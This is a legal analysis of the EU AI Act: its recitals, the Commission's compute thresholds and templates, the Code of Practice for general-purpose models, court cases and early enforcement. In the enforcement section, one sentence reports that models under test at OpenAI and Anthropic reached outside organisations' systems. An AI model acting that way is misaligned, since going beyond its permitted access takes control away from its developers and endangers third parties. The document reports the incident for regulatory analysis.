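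| 107 | Article 53(1)(d) requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary of training content | Providers should list the main data collections and describe other sources in narrative form |
| 109 | Articles 51 to 55 do not mention companies that modify somebody else's model | Their duties should cover only the modification |
| 114 | Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not say for how long | They should do so continuously, over the model's entire lifecycle |

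Recitals 98 and 107 clarify vague terms, as the GDPR's recital on "undertaking" did, so a court would probably follow them. Recitals 106 and 114 are more contentious because they might add duties that the articles do not contain.

### Copyright duties for training outside the EU

EU copyright law allows text and data mining, the automated analysis of lawfully accessible works, unless the rightsholder has opted out. Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including by identifying and respecting these opt-outs. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*, recital 106 extends this duty to mining outside the EU, so that no provider gains an advantage in the EU market by applying lower standards elsewhere.

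The case against the recital starts from the fact that copyright is territorial. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, points out that activities such as training are mainly governed by the copyright law of the place where they occur. A company that copies books in California to train a model there has arguably done nothing that EU copyright law governs, so there is no EU rule for its policy to comply with. *All AIs on the EU* (2025) makes the related point that the reach abroad appears only in the recital and is not mentioned in Article 53. If the recital creates the duty, the duty fails under *Casa*.

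An English case shows the gap that recital 106 is meant to close. Getty Images sued Stability AI over an image generator but dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in the United Kingdom. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) says the recital aims to prevent this kind of regulatory arbitrage, but also reports Quintais's view that the recital causes more confusion than clarity.

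The case for the recital is that Article 53 regulates a product sold in the EU. Article 2 applies the Act to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is established, and Article 53 makes no exception for models trained abroad. The EU also sets conditions for toys and cars made elsewhere. Web crawlers outside the EU can detect and obey an opt-out as easily as those inside it.

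For opt-outs, the second argument is stronger, because Article 53 expressly requires providers to respect them and the recital only confirms that the place of training makes no difference. The argument is weaker for the rest of "Union law on copyright", because it is unclear what a company training in California would have to do to comply. A court could therefore accept recital 106 in part.

Even then, a developer that ignored an opt-out when training abroad would face a fine from the Commission under the AI Act. A publisher could not use the recital to sue for copyright infringement over copies made in California. The slide deck *Copyright and wrong* overstates the recital by reading "should" as "must" and concluding that training outside the EU offers no safe harbour. Milejska (2026), in *Copyright law in European Union law and artificial intelligence*, more cautiously finds that the conflict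 between the EU's global ambitions and territorial copyright leaves developers abroad with legal uncertainty.

### Risk management over a model's lifecycle

Article 55(1)(b) covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development, release or use. Under recital 114, providers should assess and mitigate these risks continuously, for example by monitoring the model after release. A company might accept having to assess a model once, before release, but object to monitoring it for years.

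Its best argument would be that Article 72 of the Act sets out a detailed duty of post-market monitoring for high-risk AI systems, so the legislature evidently knew how to write such a duty and did not write one for general-purpose models. Wachter and colleagues had made a similar argument about the right to an explanation, but it did not persuade the Court of Justice.

Article 55 itself mentions risks from a model's use, which nobody can fully assess before people have used the model. It also requires providers to keep track of serious incidents, many of which happen after release. Recital 114 therefore mostly makes explicit what the article implies, which *Casa* allows. A court might still refuse to treat every measure in the recital as compulsory, because the recital introduces post-market monitoring with the words "for example".

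The recital is much weaker evidence of when the duties begin. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is on the market, so the words "entire model's lifecycle" would be hard to apply to a model that its developer never releases. Under *Deutsches Milch-Kontor*, a recital cannot support a reading that clearly contradicts the articles.

The Commission nevertheless counts the lifecycle from the start of the pre-training run, in which a model learns from most of its data. This position is easier to defend for a model that the provider later releases, since Article 55 mentions development and Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission once it knows its model will reach the systemic-risk threshold. After enforcement began, a dispute arose over models still in testing.

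### The thresholds in the July 2025 guidelines

The Commission published its guidelines on general-purpose models on 18 July 2025, about two weeks before the duties began to apply. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* state that they are "not legally binding" but "will guide enforcement". When it consulted on them, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that the Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

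A provider that relies on the Commission's guidelines has some protection, because under *Dansk Rørindustri* the Commission would have to justify treating one company more strictly than the guidelines provide. But the Commission calls the main figures in the guidelines "indicative", which makes an exception easier to justify.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single calculations, such as multiplications) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission had suggested 10²² in its April 2025 consultation and raised the figure tenfold in three months. A model above the threshold can still fall outside the definition if it performs only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcription or weather forecasting.

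PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* links this figure to recital 98 and its billion parameters. The two measures do not always agree, however. A common estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. For a model with one billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, this gives:

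6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²²

A model with one billion parameters is large enough for recital 98, and 2 trillion training tokens is surely "a large amount of data", but training it on that many tokens takes only about an eighth of the guidelines' figure of 10²³ floating-point operations. It would need nearly 17 trillion tokens to reach that figure. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) suggests that models of this size would typically reach it with substantial datasets, which seems optimistic.

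If the recital and the guidelines conflict, a court would probably give more weight to the recital because the legislature adopted it. But the conflict may never reach a court, because the Commission supervises these providers itself and a developer has no reason to complain about a guideline that exempts its model.

### When a company that modifies a model becomes its provider

Many companies fine-tune an existing model, meaning they train it further on their own data. Recital 109 limits their duties to the modification, which suggests that all of them have some duties, but the guidelines exempt most of them. As PYMNTS reports, the Commission treats such a company as a provider only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is that the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original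 model.

Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that this rule does not apply to the original developer, whose later changes remain part of the same model's lifecycle.

Suppose that a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, and that two other companies train it further:

| | Additional tokens | Computation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
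| Original developer | 15 trillion (initial training) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Provider of a general-purpose model, but below the 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk |
| Law firm | 100 billion | 4.2 × 10²² | Below a third of the original (2.1 × 10²⁴), so not a provider |
| Software company | 6 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Above a third, so it becomes a provider |

The software company has to document its changes, have a copyright policy for them and summarise its additional training data. The law firm is not a provider, because it used only about 2% of the computation that would make it one.

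The result for the law firm changes if it cannot find out or estimate how much computation the developer used. The guidelines then set the threshold at a third of 10²³, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. The law firm has exceeded the lower threshold, about 3.3 × 10²², so the same fine-tuning would make it a provider. The rule is meant to be easy to apply and usually is, but it is odd that the firm's status can depend on whether the developer kept its figure secret.

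In another respect, the guidelines are stricter than recital 109. If the original model has systemic risk and the modifier exceeds the threshold, the modifier has to meet all the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's overview. The recital would limit the duties to the modification. The Commission's approach makes practical sense because the risks of a modification are hard to assess without assessing the whole model. But a modifier facing a fine could cite the recital against the guidelines, much as the Dutch tennis association used recital 47 against its regulator.

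### The number in Article 51

The systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a hundred times higher than the guidelines' figure. It also has a different legal status because it is in Article 51(2), which the Parliament and the Council voted on. The law presumes that a model above the threshold has high-impact capabilities, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider can present evidence that the model poses no systemic risk, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the evidence, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's overview.

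A court has to apply 10²⁵ but could decide that 10²³ is a poor measure of generality. The Commission also cannot change the Article 51 figure by rewriting a guideline. It has to adopt a delegated act, a binding measure that the Parliament or the Council can block. (A provider below 10²⁵ is not entirely safe, because the Commission can also designate a model on other grounds.)

The guidelines are not binding, but they affect how the statutory threshold applies because they determine what computation a provider should count. Computation used to generate synthetic training data counts, even if the developer later discards the data, whereas failed experiments do not. Estimates need to be accurate to within 30%, so a provider that estimates 9 × 10²⁴ could actually have used 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. Article 51 does not explain how to treat that margin of error.

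### A template that providers have to follow

The template for the training-data summary has more force than ordinary guidelines, which interpret an existing duty. Article 53(1)(d) requires providers to write the summary "according to a template provided by the AI Office", so a provider that publishes the same information in its own format has not complied with the article.

The Commission published the template on 24 July 2025, nine days before providers of new models had to use it. Among other things, providers have to list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content, with a lower requirement for small companies. This percentage isn't in the Act and no legislature voted on it, but providers have to follow it because a binding article refers to the template.

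In November 2025, the Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Publication alone does not make the template binding. Article 55 requires providers to report such incidents but does not mention a template, so a provider that sends all the relevant facts in a letter should still comply.

Providers can use Recital 107 to argue against too much detail. It describes a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", in a simple narrative form that protects trade secrets, and a long list of domains looks rather technical. The Commission could reply that, under the same recital, the summary should help copyright holders enforce their rights, and that a publisher needs to know whether a developer scraped its website. The Commission's argument seems better, since a summary can only be "sufficiently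 detailed" for some purpose and the recital identifies one.

A provider challenging the template in court would have had better prospects than Meta had in challenging the EDPB's opinion, because the article makes the template binding. But the Treaty allows only two months to bring an action for annulment, so a provider that objects now would probably have to wait for a fine and challenge the template in its defence.

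### Late guidelines and the AI Omnibus

The Commission has published several other guidelines on the Act, some of them after the rules they explain began to apply:

| Text | Original start of the rules | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | 4 February 2025 |
| Guidelines on the definition of an AI system | 2 February 2025 | 6 February 2025 |
| Guidelines on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 18 July 2025 |
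| Template for the training-data summary | 2 August 2025 | 24 July 2025 |
| Guidelines on high-risk classification | 2 August 2026 | Due by 2 February 2026; still a draft in August 2026 |

The two-day delay in the guidelines on prohibited practices did little damage, because authorities could not impose fines for those practices until August 2025. Companies could also consult the recitals. For example, Article 5 bans software that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and recital 18 explains that fatigue is not an emotion. A haulage company with software that detects tired drivers could rely on this recital before the Commission's guidelines repeated the point.

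The guidelines on the definition of an AI system also build on a recital. Article 3(1) describes a system that "infers" how to produce its outputs. Recital 12 excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people, and the guidelines add examples such as basic data processing and simple forecasts based on past averages. These examples matter because the Act's rules for AI systems do not apply to software outside the definition.

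The delay to the high-risk guidelines was more serious. The Act's strictest rules apply to uses such as hiring, credit and education, but Article 6(3) exempts a system that performs only a "narrow procedural task". Recital 53 gives a few examples, including software that finds duplicates among many applications. A company that sells software for sorting CVs needs more guidance than this to know whether it has to go through the full compliance procedure, and the Act required the Commission to provide that guidance six months before the rules applied.

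In November 2025 the Commission proposed making the start date of the high-risk rules depend on when technical standards and other support, including guidelines, were ready. The AI Omnibus, the amending law adopted in 2026, set fixed dates instead. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives them as 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems, a delay of sixteen months, and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The missing standards were probably the main reason for the postponement, but the late guidelines also contributed, even though they are non-binding.

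A company that prepared for August 2026 using recitals and drafts spent money earlier than its competitors and might be less willing to do that next time.

According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the Omnibus also made the Act stricter by adding a ninth prohibited practice, AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material. This ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Providers of existing generative systems have also had to put machine-readable marks on their output since that date, when a short transition period ended. Wilson Sonsini notes that the Omnibus did not change the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, so those began in August as planned.

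### The AI Act in court

Courts have so far used the Act's articles more than its recitals, mainly to interpret copyright law. In *Kneschke v LAION*, a photographer sued a German association that had downloaded one of his pictures to build a dataset of images and captions. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim under the exception for scientific research. It also discussed the general exception for text and data mining. It cited Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act, which requires AI developers to respect opt-outs from such mining, as evidence that the exception covers data collection for AI training.

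An appeal court upheld the result in December 2025. The *Policy Paper Update on AI and Copyright* (2026), by the German industry association Bitkom, describes "broad agreement" on this reading, which benefits Bitkom's members.

The LAION download took place years before the AI Act existed, and a later law is only indirect evidence of what an earlier one means. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) adds that neither the Act's definitions nor the Commission's guidelines on them expressly bear on EU intellectual property law.

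In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a Munich court held in November 2025 that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that this was copying beyond what the text and data mining exception allows. Wyczik (2025), in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, criticises the judgment for mistaking training for copying. Hacker (2026), in *AI in EU Law*, contrasts the judgment with the English ruling in the Getty case, where the judge found that the model did not store copies of the pictures.

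The EU Court of Justice received its first case on generative AI in April 2025. The Hungarian publisher Like Company had reported on its website that a singer wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. When a user asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarise the article, the answer included a special pool and its measurements. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) notes that neither was in the article. Like Company sued Google over the use of its articles in answers and in training.

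At the hearing in March 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar asked Google where it had trained its models, according to IE-Forum's *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright*. Google argued that Hungarian law applied to the claim but could not apply to training in another country. Recital 106 addresses this territorial problem.

Advocate General Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. He advised the judges to declare the questions about training inadmissible, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles and because training is not an "online use" of a press publication (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). But he also said that the mining exception generally permits training. He warned that some of his views on these hypothetical questions were provisional (Szpunar,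 *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that Szpunar's opinion pointed to the training-data summary when considering how rightsholders could check whether developers respect their opt-outs. This matches the purpose in recital 107, although Article 53 imposes the duty to publish the summary. But the template covers only the largest sources, so a publisher whose domain is missing from the list cannot be sure that nobody scraped it.

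The judges began deliberating in November. If they follow Szpunar and decline to answer the training questions, they will not rule on recital 106, and a court may not do so until a provider contests a fine.

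## The code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2024 to 2026

Before the AI Act, the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, already encouraged companies to join voluntary codes of conduct. Under recital 104, if a platform refuses the Commission's invitation to join a code "without proper explanations", the Commission could take the refusal into account when deciding whether the platform has breached the DSA. Under the same recital, joining a code does not in itself create a presumption of compliance.

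The best-known of these codes covers disinformation. Large platforms signed a first version in 2018 and a stricter one in 2022, and Twitter, now X, left in May 2023. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA for misleading verification badges, a deficient advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to data. Leaving the code was not one of the infringements, and the Commission does not seem to have used recital 104 against anyone so far.

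In February 2025 the Commission endorsed the disinformation code as an official DSA code, effective that July. From then on, the independent auditors whom large platforms must hire under the DSA also had to check whether signatories kept their commitments. Before the commitments gained this additional legal weight, Google told the Commission that it would not carry out those on fact-checking in its search engine and on YouTube.

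### What adherence proves

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) of the AI Act let providers of general-purpose models rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. No such standard was expected soon when the Code of Practice was published in July 2025. Recital 117 calls codes a "central tool" for compliance.

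A provider that follows a harmonised standard benefits from a presumption of conformity, whereas one that follows the Code only has evidence in its favour. Suppose two developers test whether their models can help hackers, one following a standard exactly and the other following the Code exactly, and the Commission later considers both sets of tests too weak. The Commission would have to rebut the presumption that the first developer complied. It could weigh the second developer's adherence to the Code against the other evidence and decide that the tests fell short of Article 55.

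The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The European Commission's web page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, is more encouraging. It says signatories "can show they comply with the AI Act by adhering to the code", which a company executive reading quickly could easily mistake for a presumption of compliance.

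Providers that do not adhere to a code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. The AI Act is stricter than the DSA here because this duty is in an article and applies even if the company had good reasons for refusing.

The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 101* also requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount of a fine, but does not specify whether they should raise or lower it. A provider that kept its commitments can presumably expect a lower fine, but it is unclear whether one that signed and then ignored them should pay more than one that never signed. The Commission can impose a fine only if it finds an infringement of the Act or a failure to cooperate, such as withholding information, so breaking a commitment is not enough by itself.

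### The end of "general validity"

The Act originally gave the Commission a more powerful option. Under the old Article 56(6), reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission could approve a code through an implementing act, a binding measure adopted with the involvement of a committee of member states. Approval would give the code "general validity" in the EU, but the Act did not explain what this meant. On one reading, the Code would have become the only way to demonstrate compliance, even for companies that had refused to sign it.

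The Commission can no longer approve a code by implementing act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced Article 56(6) in July 2026, and the Commission now only assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publishes the result. Recital 41 of the Omnibus explains that an implementing act was not strictly necessary because codes have "limited legal effect" and do not grant a presumption of conformity.

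The amended *Article 56* still lets the Commission adopt binding "common rules" on the same duties if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. Using this power now would be awkward because the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, declared the Code adequate in August 2025.

The amendment left inconsistencies in the text. Article 53(4) still refers to an "approved" code, although the approval procedure is gone. Recital 41 fills that gap by explaining that providers should be able to rely on a code "assessed as adequate". But it cites Article 54(2), which concerns providers' authorised representatives, when the correct reference is evidently Article 55(2). Recital 117 of the original Act still mentions general validity because the Omnibus amended the articles but not the original recitals. Someone who read only that recital would think the Commission could still give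 a code general validity, but under *Casa* the recital cannot restore that power.

### Four drafts in eight months

The idea of a code entered the negotiations late. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed detailed rules for the most general models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" instead. The final Act combined the two approaches by setting broad duties in its articles and providing for a code to make them concrete.

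The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, unpaid and mostly from institutions outside the EU, to lead four working groups. More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Model providers had their own workshops with the experts, while the others mostly sent written comments and attended large online meetings where few could speak. The providers' greater access is defensible, because only they can sign the Code and they know the technology best, but they were also the companies the Code was meant to constrain.

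The first draft, from November 2024, had 36 pages. The second, five weeks later, had 66 pages and added key performance indicators meant to measure whether companies kept their commitments. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the indicators and told stakeholders not to expect them in the final version. It contained 18 commitments, 16 of them only for models with systemic risk. The final text has 12 commitments. It was published on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline of 2 May and about three weeks before the duties began to apply.

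Dropping the indicators makes the code harder to enforce, because a broken promise to maintain a "state-of-the-art" framework is harder to prove than a missed numerical target. The experts were free to omit them, since Article 56(4) mentions indicators only "as appropriate".

In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the third draft made it optional to assess many risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Organisations of authors and publishers thought the copyright rules were too weak. More than 40 European chief executives asked for a two-year pause in the Act's application. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that the Commission refused to delay enforcement at that time.

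The experts signed a declaration that keeps the details of the drafting confidential until July 2030. Courts sometimes use drafting history to interpret a law, as the Court of Justice did in *Planet49*, but until that date anyone interpreting the Code will have little drafting history beyond the published drafts.

### What signatories have to disclose

The Code has three chapters. In the copyright chapter, signatories promise, among other things, not to circumvent paywalls when they collect training data, to exclude known piracy sites and to respect machine-readable opt-outs. The chapters on transparency and on safety and security create most of the paperwork:

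| Document | What it covers | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Documentation Form | Design, training data, computation and energy use | AI Office, national authorities and companies that build on the model, each for its own part | On request |
| Safety and security framework | How the provider assesses and reduces systemic risks | AI Office, unredacted | Within five business days of its confirmation |
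| Model report | The risk assessment and safeguards for one model | AI Office | Before release |
| Summaries of the last two | A high-level description | The public | If necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks |

The framework is the most demanding of these. A provider has to define tiers of systemic risk, describe the safeguards it would need at each tier, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. Article 55 does not mention tiers or forecasts. The provider also has to describe whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence its decision to release a model.

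The provider must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the systemic-risk threshold, and at least two weeks before release. A provider that notifies on 1 March and plans to release the model on 5 April has until 22 March to confirm the framework. It must then reassess the framework at least once a year, or earlier if it has reason to think the framework no longer works, for instance after a serious incident.

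The public learns much less than the AI Office. Article 55 does not require providers to publish anything about their safety work, so even a summary goes beyond it. But artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that summaries are due only when needed to reduce risks, with an exception for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than others. The provider makes the first judgement on both points, so outsiders who find no summary cannot tell whether the provider broke its commitment or concluded that it had none.

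### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. It wrote this definition for AI systems, such as a chatbot, whereas Article 55 deals with the models inside them. The Code uses the same four kinds of harm for models, adds serious cybersecurity breaches, and sets a deadline for each. Article 73, on high-risk AI systems, already had fixed deadlines:

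| What the incident led to | Code: first report on a model | Article 73: report on a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model's weights | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 15 days |

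This similarity makes the Code's deadlines easier to defend as an interpretation of "undue delay", since the legislature chose the same numbers for comparable harm. The five-day deadline has no such support. The draft guidance on incidents that the European Commission (2025) published in September 2025 does not support that deadline either, because it covers only Article 73, not reports on general-purpose models.

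The Code's reporting deadlines run from the moment a signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) points out that a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the disruption is enough. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), after the first report signatories must send updates every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. They must also watch for incidents that others discover, including those described in media reports and research papers. To make companies less reluctant to report, one of the Code's recitals states that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing".

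BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the two-day and five-day limits as "timelines specified in the EU AI Act". For general-purpose models they are in the Code, so the law firm has made the same kind of mistake as the headline that credited the GDPR with banning pre-ticked boxes. The difference could matter in three situations:

- A signatory reports a disrupted power grid after three days. It has missed the Code's deadline, but the Commission can fine it only if three days was also an undue delay under Article 55.
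- A signatory learns that its model's advice put somebody in hospital, has all the facts on the first day, and waits until the fifteenth. It has kept to the Code, yet the Commission could still find an undue delay, because adherence is not conclusive evidence.
- A company outside the Code discovers that somebody has stolen its model's weights, with no harm so far. It can argue that this is not a serious incident under the Act's definition and that it has nothing to report.

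The wording of the definition seems to support the third argument quite strongly. But the argument would be uncomfortable to make, because the theft of a powerful model's weights is among the events a regulator would most want to know about.

### Who signed

Some 26 companies were on the first list of signatories, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). A newsletter, *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), counted 29 the following February. By September 2026 the Commission's page listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, plus xAI for one chapter. It is unclear why the list shrank, but it still included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

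| Position | Companies | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| Signed everything | Google, among others | Google signed despite concerns about copyright, trade secrets and slower releases |
| Signed only safety and security | xAI | It supported the safety chapter but called other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright rules overreach |
| Refused | Meta | It objected to legal uncertainty and to measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" |

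Chinese developers were also missing from the list in February 2026.

xAI's choice is legally odd. Article 56(7) lets providers of models without systemic risk limit themselves to the duties in Article 53, which the transparency and copyright chapters cover. xAI did the opposite, and no article provides for that. The Commission accepted the signature and stated that xAI has to demonstrate its compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. A court is unlikely ever to examine this, because neither side has a reason to complain.

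Meta's main objection, that the Code goes beyond the AI Act, has some merit. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* quotes the assurance that the Code helps providers meet existing duties "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens". This assurance is hard to reconcile with the forecasts, the published summaries or the five-day deadline. A voluntary text may go beyond the law if companies are free to refuse it, but it is unclear how free they are. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that a provider outside the Code could compare its measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, which would still make the Code its benchmark. They also warn that such a provider may receive more requests for information.

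The European Commission, in turn, promised signatories in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that it "will focus its enforcement on monitoring their adherence to the code". Under *Dansk Rørindustri*, a signatory that kept its commitments would have a credible defence if the Commission tried to fine it for something the Code allowed. The promise covers only the focus of enforcement, so it does not give signatories immunity. Signing also has a drawback, because signatories agree to let the regulator check them against a text far more detailed than the law.

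For a large developer, the bargain still looks attractive. It already tests its models and has a safety framework, so the extra work is mostly documentation. It also learns in advance what the regulator will look for. On 31 July, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had explained how its practices matched the Code. The Commission's power to fine providers began on 2 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent those requests on 24 August.

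Signing also gives companies some influence over how the Code is interpreted. In February 2026 the AI Office set up a Signatory Taskforce, which it chairs and which most signatories have joined. Werner (2026), in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*, writes that members discuss how to apply the commitments and may comment on guidance documents, and that the taskforce is modelled on a similar one for the disinformation code. The AI Office publishes summaries of the meetings, subject to commercial confidentiality. Meta is not a member, although the taskforce's interpretations could easily become the standard against which the AI Office judges Meta's alternative measures. Campaigners and researchers are not members either, though the taskforce may gather their views.

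### Reading a voluntary text like a statute

The safety and security chapter looks a lot like legislation. It opens with ten recitals, beginning with "Whereas", and each commitment cites the articles and recitals it is based on. One recital calls for "purposive interpretation" focused on systemic risk, and for reading the chapter in accordance with any AI Office guidance.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which the EU Publications Office released on 28 October, examines Commitment 8, on who within a company is responsible for systemic risk. Measure 8.1 distinguishes four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. One of the other two measures requires adequate resources, including computing power, for the people with these responsibilities, and the other requires a "healthy risk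 culture".

The report interprets these measures with the methods courts apply to laws, starting with the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding text and related law, and then the purpose. It also considers proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should be read so that it has a practical effect. It adds best practices from other safety-critical industries and ends with recommendations, including a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

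Article 55 is the only binding text of the four that connect the law to that checklist. It requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not mention internal responsibilities. Recital 114 gives "accountability and governance processes" as an example of how to meet this requirement. The Code turns the example into a commitment with three measures, and the report turns one of those measures into the checklist.

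An advantage of the method is that a company can see how the report reached its conclusions and argue with each step. But judges developed these methods for texts that bind people whether or not they agree. The code binds a signatory, if at all, because the signatory agreed to it, so there is a good case for asking first what signatories understood when they signed, as one would with a contract. *Effet utile* tends to enlarge duties, and a company whose commitments grow can decline to sign the next version. The principle of proportionality gives the report some protection against this problem. Samwald and colleagues also included a recital under which companies that achieve equal or better safety by other means deserve recognition.

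The checklist is not compulsory, but it is the most detailed official publication on how to comply well with Commitment 8, and AI Office staff will probably consult it when they review a framework.

### The second code, on marking AI-generated content

A separate code covers Article 50 of the Act, which requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable way and those who publish deepfakes to disclose them. Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) dates the code's publication to 10 June 2026. Providers that sign the code commit to using both digitally signed metadata embedded in the file and watermarks that people cannot perceive. Metadata is easy to remove, for instance by taking a screenshot, so the watermark serves as a backup.

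The European Commission announced more than 180 signatories to the code on AI-generated content when Article 50 began to apply in August, eight times as many as the general-purpose AI code had in September. The difference is weak evidence of which code is better, because Article 50 applies to far more organisations, including companies that only use generative AI to publish content, whereas few companies in the world train general-purpose models. Labelling a deepfake also costs much less than producing a safety framework.

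The two codes also differ in legal effect. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) expressly let model providers rely on a code and require those that do not to demonstrate alternative means of compliance. Article 50 contains neither rule. The Commission now has to assess whether adherence to the marking code is adequate to ensure compliance, and can impose common rules if it is not. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* still tells companies that do not sign to demonstrate compliance by other means. This is sensible advice, since any company may have to defend its practices to a regulator, but the legal basis for treating it as a separate duty is weaker than it is for model providers.

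National authorities enforce much of Article 50, but the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. In *Expedia*, a Commission notice did not bind the French competition authority. If the same reasoning applies here, a publisher that labels its deepfakes as the code prescribes could still have to persuade a national regulator that it had complied with Article 50.

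## The first months of AI Act enforcement, August to December 2026

The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties did. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models they were testing had reached the systems of outside organisations. Much of the AI Office's work in the following months concerned whether the Act covers such cases and, if so, what it requires.

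### Formal powers and a preference for dialogue

The Act gives the AI Office, acting for the Commission, four formal measures against a provider:

| Measure | Article | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents and information | 91 | The request must state its legal basis and purpose |
| Evaluate the model | 92 | The information is insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk |
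| Request that the provider reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | 93 | To order risk reduction, an evaluation must have raised a serious and substantiated concern |
| Fine the provider | 101 | The provider infringed the Act or failed to cooperate, intentionally or negligently |

The AI Office prefers to start with dialogue. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a page on its AI Act help desk, calls "technical compliance dialogues" with providers "a first tool of choice". The Commission expected these dialogues to continue and if anything intensify after August, with formal powers used only when dialogue is not enough. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes supervision before August as very cooperative.

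Dialogue suits a regulator that knows much less about the models than the companies do, and a company can change its practice without anyone having to prove an infringement. But dialogue produces no decision that the company could challenge, and competitors do not learn what the AI Office considered adequate. Article 93 partly addresses this. If a provider offers commitments during a formal dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding by decision. Signing the Code of Practice does not make a company's promises legally binding.

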